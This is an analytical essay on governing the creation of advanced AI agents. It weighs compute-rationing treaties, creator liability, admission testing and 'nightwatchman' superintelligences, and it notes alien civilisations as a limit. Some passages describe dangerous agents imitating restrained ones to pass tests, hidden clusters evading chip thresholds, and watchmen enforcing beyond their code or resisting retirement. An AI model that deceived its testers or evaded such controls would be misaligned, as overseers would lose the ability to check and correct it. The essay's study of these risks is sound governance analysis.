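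Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locusts. Assadi is more hesitant, partly because competition may be too strong for anyone to redirect. Assadi also thinks that encouraging coordination between states may be more promising than encouraging a world government.

### Alien civilisations

Even if signatories controlled the creation of every agent on Earth and in its colonies, they could not control agents that arose elsewhere. A world government is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense if an alien civilisation is within reach. Assadi leaves aliens out of the argument, but credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the same problem recurs whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Carlsmith expects that signatories who met a fully grown civilisation of locusts would lose to it or be drawn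 into an arms race.

As with screening new agents, the chance that such civilisations exist depends on the number of cases and the probability in each case. There are a great many planets, but nobody knows how likely each is to produce intelligent life.

Hanson and colleagues think other civilisations probably exist. They assume that intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them. Many small stars last far longer than the sun, so if their planets can support life, most civilisations should appear long after ours.

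Humanity therefore looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that "loud" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later arrivals. They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We would see no sign of them yet if they travel nearly as fast as light, because they would arrive soon after their light does.

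The astrophysicist Avi Loeb objects that small stars may not support life for long and that travel near the speed of light would need unrealistic amounts of energy. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that he infers the high speed from the empty sky, and that the travellers could be millions or billions of years more advanced than we are. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps, which would weaken the case for thinking humanity early. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends hard steps, which would limit intelligence to a few lucky planets, as the simplest explanation for why we see no one.

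Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how easily we can be too confident that aliens exist. In their simplified example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 inhabited ones, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10^43. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few very low values are enough to make life extremely rare.

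Using more realistic ranges and accounting for the fact that nobody has detected aliens, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe. The ranges are wide because the answer depends on how we interpret the lack of detections. Failing to hear radio signals from nearby stars is weak evidence that we are alone, but the apparent absence of settlers in our galaxy is much stronger evidence. Carlsmith guesses that life is extremely rare and that there may be nobody else within reach.

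In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) object that humanity's existence is evidence too. They rule out any estimate so low that even one civilisation would have been very unlikely to arise in the observable universe. In their calculation, the share of possibilities in which the expected number of civilisations, including ours, is below one falls from 26% to 2.4%. For the galaxy, it falls only from 48% to 32%.

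Baak and Snoek's result depends on treating our existence as a surprise that a good theory should predict. If the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, civilisations may arise somewhere even if they are absurdly rare, and each will find itself in a region that has one. The 2.4% is also not the chance that we are alone, because if the expected number of civilisations is exactly one, their figures give only a 42% chance that anyone else exists. Some of the others would be in galaxies too far away for them ever to reach us.

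*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) simulates many combinations of assumptions and finds strikingly low chances of contact. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that the lack of visible galaxy-wide civilisations does not rule out machines that expand quietly.

If aliens do exist, the signatories would lose much more territory to them under some kinds of restraint than under others. Imagine a civilisation a billion light-years away that starts expanding now at close to the speed of light. If the signatories do the same, the two meet halfway, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If the signatories first spend a million years deciding what they want, the border moves towards them by half a million light-years, a thousandth of the distance they would have covered. If they instead agree to travel at half the speed permanently, they get only a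 third of the way. With such neighbours on every side, they would end up with about 30% of the volume they could have had.

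## Ways of controlling creation and what they cost

Signatories can do nothing about agents that a distant civilisation creates. For agents that arise within reach, signatories can ration the machines, hold creators responsible for their creations, admit only agents that pass a test, or send an enforcer with every new colony.

### Rationing computing power

The most detailed plan for rationing machines comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

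The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed, and limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. New runs need approval if they use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not if they use less.

Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring the chips. Within 120 days, each member must place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore finish a small run quickly, but a banned run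 would take long enough for others to notice.

Several articles are about states that refuse to sign. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Article VIII forbids members to assist prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

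If these measures fail, Article XII permits "protective actions" against anyone, member or not, on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyber-sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on hardware. Since a treaty cannot bind states that never accepted it, the draft bases them on the right of self-defence. Except in emergencies, members must first try milder measures such as sanctions. Under Article XV, a state may leave the treaty on a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters, and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards.

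In a post about non-member states, MIRI also proposes inducements to join, such as access to the members' supervised clusters and help with costs for poorer countries. It expects the holdouts' own chips to wear out. But members have to pay to monitor even a harmless holdout, and a dangerous one could become much stronger if a few researchers moved there.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows heavily from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and built them. That is a respectable record for a treaty that can tolerate a few failures. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty could not tolerate any.

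They also concede that the treaty would require members to give up some benefits of AI and expose sensitive information to inspectors, and that it would create powers an authoritarian government could abuse.

### How fast the thresholds wear out

Scher and colleagues admit that technical progress could weaken their draft agreement. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less computing to produce a model of the same ability. The draft's commentary assumes that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of ten, with an 80% chance that it is between two and 50. The high estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

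Suppose that training a dangerous agent takes exactly 10^24 FLOP on the day the treaty starts, and that progress continues.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough | H100s that could train the agent in two years, if they start two years after the treaty does |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 0.16 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.004 |

At the tenfold rate, by the treaty's second anniversary a hidden cluster of 16 chips could train the agent in about a week. To keep the original two-year margin, members would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than a fifth of a chip, which would mean inspecting ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

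Chips are also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar buys 49% more AI chip performance each year. If that continued, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $68,000 in 2030, and far more people could afford a cluster just under the limit.

The draft responds by banning research that would make training much more efficient or produce better AI chips. A cap on the size of training runs might slow some of this progress even without a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help more as runs get bigger. Ho finds this plausible but notes that the experiments were tiny and that the conclusion extrapolates from them by a factor of about 100,000. He thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and a cap on computing would do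 less to stop that.

Members would have trouble even knowing how quickly to lower the thresholds, because estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, as Tadepalli (2026) finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The research ban would be easiest to enforce while the researchers are human. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000, few enough to interview. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that such restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

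A pause can become unstable even if nobody discovers anything. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival powers that have stopped advancing but keep accumulating chips. The more chips a cheat has when it breaks out, the sooner it catches up and the less time its rival has to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as chips accumulate, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of the pause, and under six months if it broke out two years later. The agreement holds for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it never holds if monitoring costs twice as much.

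These figures come from a scenario, so the trend is more informative than the dates. The MIRI draft offers a partial remedy in Article VI, which would let its governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

The draft pact has a bigger gap in that it makes new kinds of agent hard to create but leaves existing kinds easy to copy. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, and no one can prove that they have deleted every copy. The draft lets people keep running existing models, which its drafters considered safe in 2025. If the fourth agent in the data centre needed two chips, a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could run eight copies of it.

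### Making creators answerable

Members could regulate whoever creates an agent rather than the machines. The creator would have to register the agent, get a licence before running it, and pay for any harm it did. Registration lets members identify whom to pursue, but only if agents have identifiers they cannot remove.

The MIRI draft treaty requires a strict licence of this kind for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The applicant must hand over the training code and give officials access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. If the model starts to show worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body can order a halt.

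In their commentary, Scher and colleagues also mention a licence for chips. Each new chip would contain a lock that disabled it unless several countries kept renewing their approval. They suggest it as a way to stop a country from leaving the agreement with its chips, but it could also restrain copies and newcomers that had never promised anything, because the lock applies to whatever runs on the chip. Members could also use it to shut down one another's economies, which may be why the licence was left out of the draft.

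Holding creators liable for the harm their agents do requires no inspectors, because each creator decides whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million from releasing an agent that has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so a developer who had to pay for all of it would not release the agent. But a developer with only $200 million can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million and releasing the agent is profitable. In this example, liability deters only developers with more than $1 billion to lose, or $2 billion if courts trace just half of such harms to the right creator.

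Compulsory insurance or a bond like the one Shulman and Bostrom proposed for parents would help, but both would exclude small creators, including careful ones. Neither works for a disaster that leaves nobody to collect the money. MIRI makes this point about companies in non-member states, which would keep the profits from approaching catastrophe but would not be around to pay if they caused one. Barnett mentions liability only as an option for governments willing to accept considerably less assurance, and therefore less safety.

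Creators also become harder to hold responsible as lineages get longer. A programmer whose agent keeps copying itself may soon be responsible for thousands of agents, most of which the programmer has never examined. The members could make each agent liable for the agents it creates, but an agent with no property has nothing to lose, and one with copies can escape liability by deleting itself. It is probably better to keep the first owner liable for the whole lineage. That gives owners a reason to prevent unplanned copying, provided they still control their agents.

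A licensing rule would cover the eleventh agent if its programmer lived under a member's laws. The twelfth agent already existed when the rule was made, so its creation needed no licence. A member's courts could still require a licence for its future copies, unless the agent and its owner were both outside that member's jurisdiction.

### Testing agents before admission

Whoever issues a licence must be able to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. This is easiest for copies, which members could check repeatedly against the original, as Bostrom suggested for uploads. Software can compute a short fingerprint of each file and compare them, since the fingerprints will almost certainly differ if the files differ at all. If a single check missed one faulty copy in a thousand, three independent checks would miss one in a billion.

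The check shows only that the copy matches the original, so a perfect copy of a locust passes. A copy of a restrained agent may also stop being restrained after a year of learning.

Unlike a copy, an agent with a new design has no original to be compared with. Members could test it alongside their existing agents, but it will also meet other new agents, which may not exist at the time of the test. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues study this problem for vehicles and robots in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026). In their scheme, a regulator publishes a few reference agents, called the seed, and every developer tests its own design only against the seed.

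Admitting every agent that is safe with the seed doesn't guarantee that the admitted agents are safe with each other. Suppose agents are points on a line, and any two are safe together if they are at most 10 apart. With one seed at 0, agents at −10 and 10 would both be admitted, but they are 20 apart and therefore unsafe together. Li and colleagues call an agent "future-proof" if it can safely join any group that is safe with the seed. In this example, only an agent at 0 is future-proof.

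| Seeds | Points safe with the seeds | Future-proof points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | 0 only |
| 0 and 6 | −4 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Adding seeds makes the published test harder to pass but allows the regulator to trust more of the agents that pass it, because the seeds settle which convention those agents follow. For example, cars are safe together if they all keep to the same side of the road, but a seed that doesn't specify the side will admit both cars that keep left and cars that keep right.

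Even simple agents can be incompatible. Li and colleagues simulated warehouse robots that differed only in which nearby squares made them stop and give way. Of 256 designs, just 38 worked safely and efficiently with copies of themselves, and the largest group of designs that worked together contained five. Robots that gave way to the left inevitably collided with robots that gave way to the right.

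Li and colleagues prove that a test against the seed cannot separate two agents that produce the same results in every trial, which is a problem for a restraint agreement. If a locust can imitate a restrained agent for as long as the trials last, a test that never admits a dangerous agent must reject both. The warehouse had a mild version of this problem. When the regulator recorded only whether robots crashed or ran out of time, and the seed fitted more than one convention, no reliable test could admit any agent. Recording the robots' full paths could help, and members would similarly learn more by inspecting an agent's reasoning than by checking whether it had kept to the cap.

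The definition of a safe group also allows any number of copies of each member. In the fishing simulation, an agent that always takes ten tons is safe in a group of five but ruinous in a group of ten, so it would not meet the definition, however honest it was. To meet it, an agent would have to reduce its catch as others arrived. This property is useful, but an ordinary test of good behaviour might never measure it.

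Finally, the results can become outdated as new designs appear. Li and colleagues assume a fixed range of possible designs, but point out that new designs can only shrink the set of agents that are future-proof for a given seed. The regulator can add seeds to compensate. An agent that passed honestly may still turn out to be unsafe with a design nobody had imagined, and by then it may have many copies.

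A test does nothing about agents that never apply, so it has to come with some means of keeping them off the machines.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Inspectors cannot follow a colony ship to another star, so Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes sending the enforcer with the colonists. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people against force and fraud. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world, published the proposal in August 2026 and credits the basic idea to a supplement to the scenario *AI 2040*.

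The argument is that distance weakens enforcement. If one civilisation conquers a neighbouring galaxy, others may not hear about it for millions of years, and each will prefer that somebody else deal with it. Punishment would arrive too late to deter anyone. Strong defences would protect a star system from its neighbours' armies, but a rogue system could still race to burn up unclaimed resources, trigger something like vacuum decay, or create suffering on an enormous scale. Forethought considers it inevitable that, among billions of galaxies, some system will eventually do one of these things.

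Every probe that left the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, which would work as follows.

1. It keeps a decisive military advantage in the colony that the probe founds.
2. It watches heavy industry and the use of computing power, and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
3. It stops prohibited acts before they happen.
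4. It lets no probe leave unless the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys the rules against racing.

The fourth rule makes the system spread, so a newcomer born ten thousand generations later, in a colony unknown to anyone on Earth, would still find an enforcer there. The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes for shared purposes. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

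The rules can change, in Forethought's examples, because everyone votes for a new prohibition or because somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe and the watchmen need to look for it. Forethought doesn't say who counts as a legitimate authority or how such a vote would work, which is a large omission when voters can copy themselves.

Updates to the rules would also travel slowly. If probes fly at 99% of the speed of light and the rules change a million years after launch, an update sent at light speed would take 99 million years to reach them, unless they stop first. A colony could discover a new weapon long before its nightwatchman received a rule against it. Forethought suggests delaying expansion until people have settled the rules and technology is close to its limits. A delay would make little difference in competition with distant civilisations, but it could be disastrous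 if a holdout launches from a neighbouring planet in the meantime.

Forethought concedes three main costs. The first is lock-in, since a code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral and social progress. But if the code is too narrow or too easy to change, rogue colonies will get round it or rewrite it. The second is extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site, which some people would find enough on its own to make the future less valuable. The third is the risk that the watchmen would enforce more than the narrow code. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that they wouldn't.

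The remaining drawback is that all the watchmen might share a flaw. Using different designs would avoid this but would raise the chance that at least one is faulty. For example, if each design independently had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of two designs had such a flaw would be about 2%.

| | One design everywhere | Ten designs, each in a tenth of the colonies |
|---|---|---|
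| Chance that at least one design is flawed | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that every colony has a flawed watchman | 1% | Practically zero |
| Expected share of colonies with a flawed watchman | 1% | 1% |

Using ten watchman designs is much safer than using one if a flawed watchman ruins only its own colony, because most of civilisation will survive. But if one unguarded colony can destroy everything, a single design is almost ten times safer. The better choice depends on whether physics allows something like vacuum decay, which is unknown.

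Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. It thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that, free of surveillance, but cruel colonies would also go unwatched.

The proposal cannot control a probe that left before the rule took effect. It works only if someone already controls every launch from the solar system, so the members would need something close to a singleton there before they could send enforcers beyond it.

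### A nightwatchman on Earth

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a superintelligent system that might provide that control. A leading power, or preferably the United States and China together, would build this single system to keep the peace. It would prevent invasions, large bioterror attacks and attempts to disable it. It would also stop anyone from claiming large parts of space early, including by launching probes, so it could delay the first launches until a code for the space watchmen existed.

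A watchman superintelligence would control the creation of rivals by blocking training runs that might produce a comparable system, or by auditing the systems those runs produced. Other AI systems could still improve, because the watchman would keep improving itself and raising the level of capability it considered safe. Holdout countries that preferred to build their own superintelligence would have no say, because the more capable watchman would already have forbidden it.

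This watchman is much closer to the people who made it. They could correct it within hours, and the major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. The post presents it as temporary, giving people time to decide on something better. Its rules should not name the United States or China, since neither may matter much in a century.

Retiring the watchman may be harder than it sounds. According to a comment on the post, the outcome of negotiations between states depends on what happens if talks fail, and today the last resort is war. With war impossible, the outcome would depend on whatever the watchman allowed instead. A power that did well under that default could refuse every proposal to change it. So even a temporary watchman might settle who gets what, particularly in space, where there are no property rights.

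The post assumes that people already know how to build a superintelligence they can trust. The MIRI draft exists because its drafters think nobody knows how. This disagreement is the main reason the two proposals look so different.

### Policing without a police force

Honeybees control reproduction without a central enforcer. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs. The biologist Kirk Visscher found that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, but only about 0.1% of its adult males are workers' sons. A worker's egg is therefore about 75 times less likely to become an adult than a male egg laid by the queen.

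Francis Ratnieks worked out the usual explanation, which has the structure of a restraint agreement. A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to the queen's sons by 0.25. A queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages only 0.15. Each worker would gain by laying eggs herself, but she prefers the queen's sons to those of other workers, so she has her own reason to enforce the rule on others without supervision.

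Like the nightwatchman, the bees act locally and before the newcomer can do anything. But an egg cannot resist or hide its intentions, while a new superintelligence might do both. A hive can also tolerate 0.1% of males getting through, which would be far too many if one of them could destroy the hive. Most importantly, kinship gives every bee a stake in the policing, whereas a nightwatchman would care about its duties only if its designers had succeeded in making it care.

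Even the bees' system has a known weakness to copies. Cape honeybee workers in South Africa can lay eggs that develop into females almost identical to themselves. Since about 1990, one worker's descendants have spread through the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, whose workers fail to remove many of the parasites' eggs. The parasites lay eggs but do little work, and the colonies they enter eventually collapse.

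### Who checks the enforcers

A nightwatchman is an agent that copies itself into every colony and allows no rival. It differs from the most dangerous kind of outsider only in its goals. Comparing each copy with the original before launch would not reveal a mistake in the original or a change that occurs after a million years alone with a colony.

Identical watchmen are poor inspectors of one another because a flaw that leads one to misread the code will lead the others to misread it the same way and find nothing wrong. Shulman's joint inspection teams avoid this by having rival lineages watch each other. The American and Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft check each other in the same way. The post on the Earth watchman suggests that the two countries could each build one system, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else.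 The post does not settle what would happen if the two disagreed about Taiwan.

The post also suggests dividing the job among three systems. One would decide what to do, another would verify that the decision was within the rules, and a third would carry it out. This would protect people from the watchman but make enforcement less reliable. Suppose each system has an independent 1% chance of being flawed. If a wrongful attack requires all three to be flawed, its chance is one in a million. But if any one flawed system can block a justified action, the chance that the watchman fails to act when it should is about 3%.

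Even that protection depends on the third system being unable to use its weapons alone. A flawed enforcer might ignore written rules, so the weapons themselves would need something like the chip locks that Scher and colleagues describe, so that they worked only with the others' approval. Someone would also have to watch whoever held the keys. On Earth, rival governments could hold them. In a distant colony, the colonists are the obvious candidates, but the nightwatchman is there to restrain them.

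The designs differ mainly in whom they can reach.

| Design | Copies | Newcomers | Holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing chips and training | Weak, since existing models run on a few chips | Strong for designs that need large training runs, but weaker each year | Strong while members control the supply of chips, with force as a last resort |
| Licences and liability | Good if the maker is known, solvent and in control | Good within members' jurisdictions | None, unless the holdout depends on locked chips |
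| Matching a copy to its original | Good until the copy starts to change | None | None |
| Future-proof testing | Good for copies of agents that passed, until new designs appear | Only those that apply, and not those that can imitate a safe agent | None |
| Nightwatchman on Earth | Strong while it remains the most capable system | Strong on the same condition | Strong if it exists before any rival does |
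| Nightwatchman on every probe | Strong within each colony | Strong within each colony | None over probes that left earlier |
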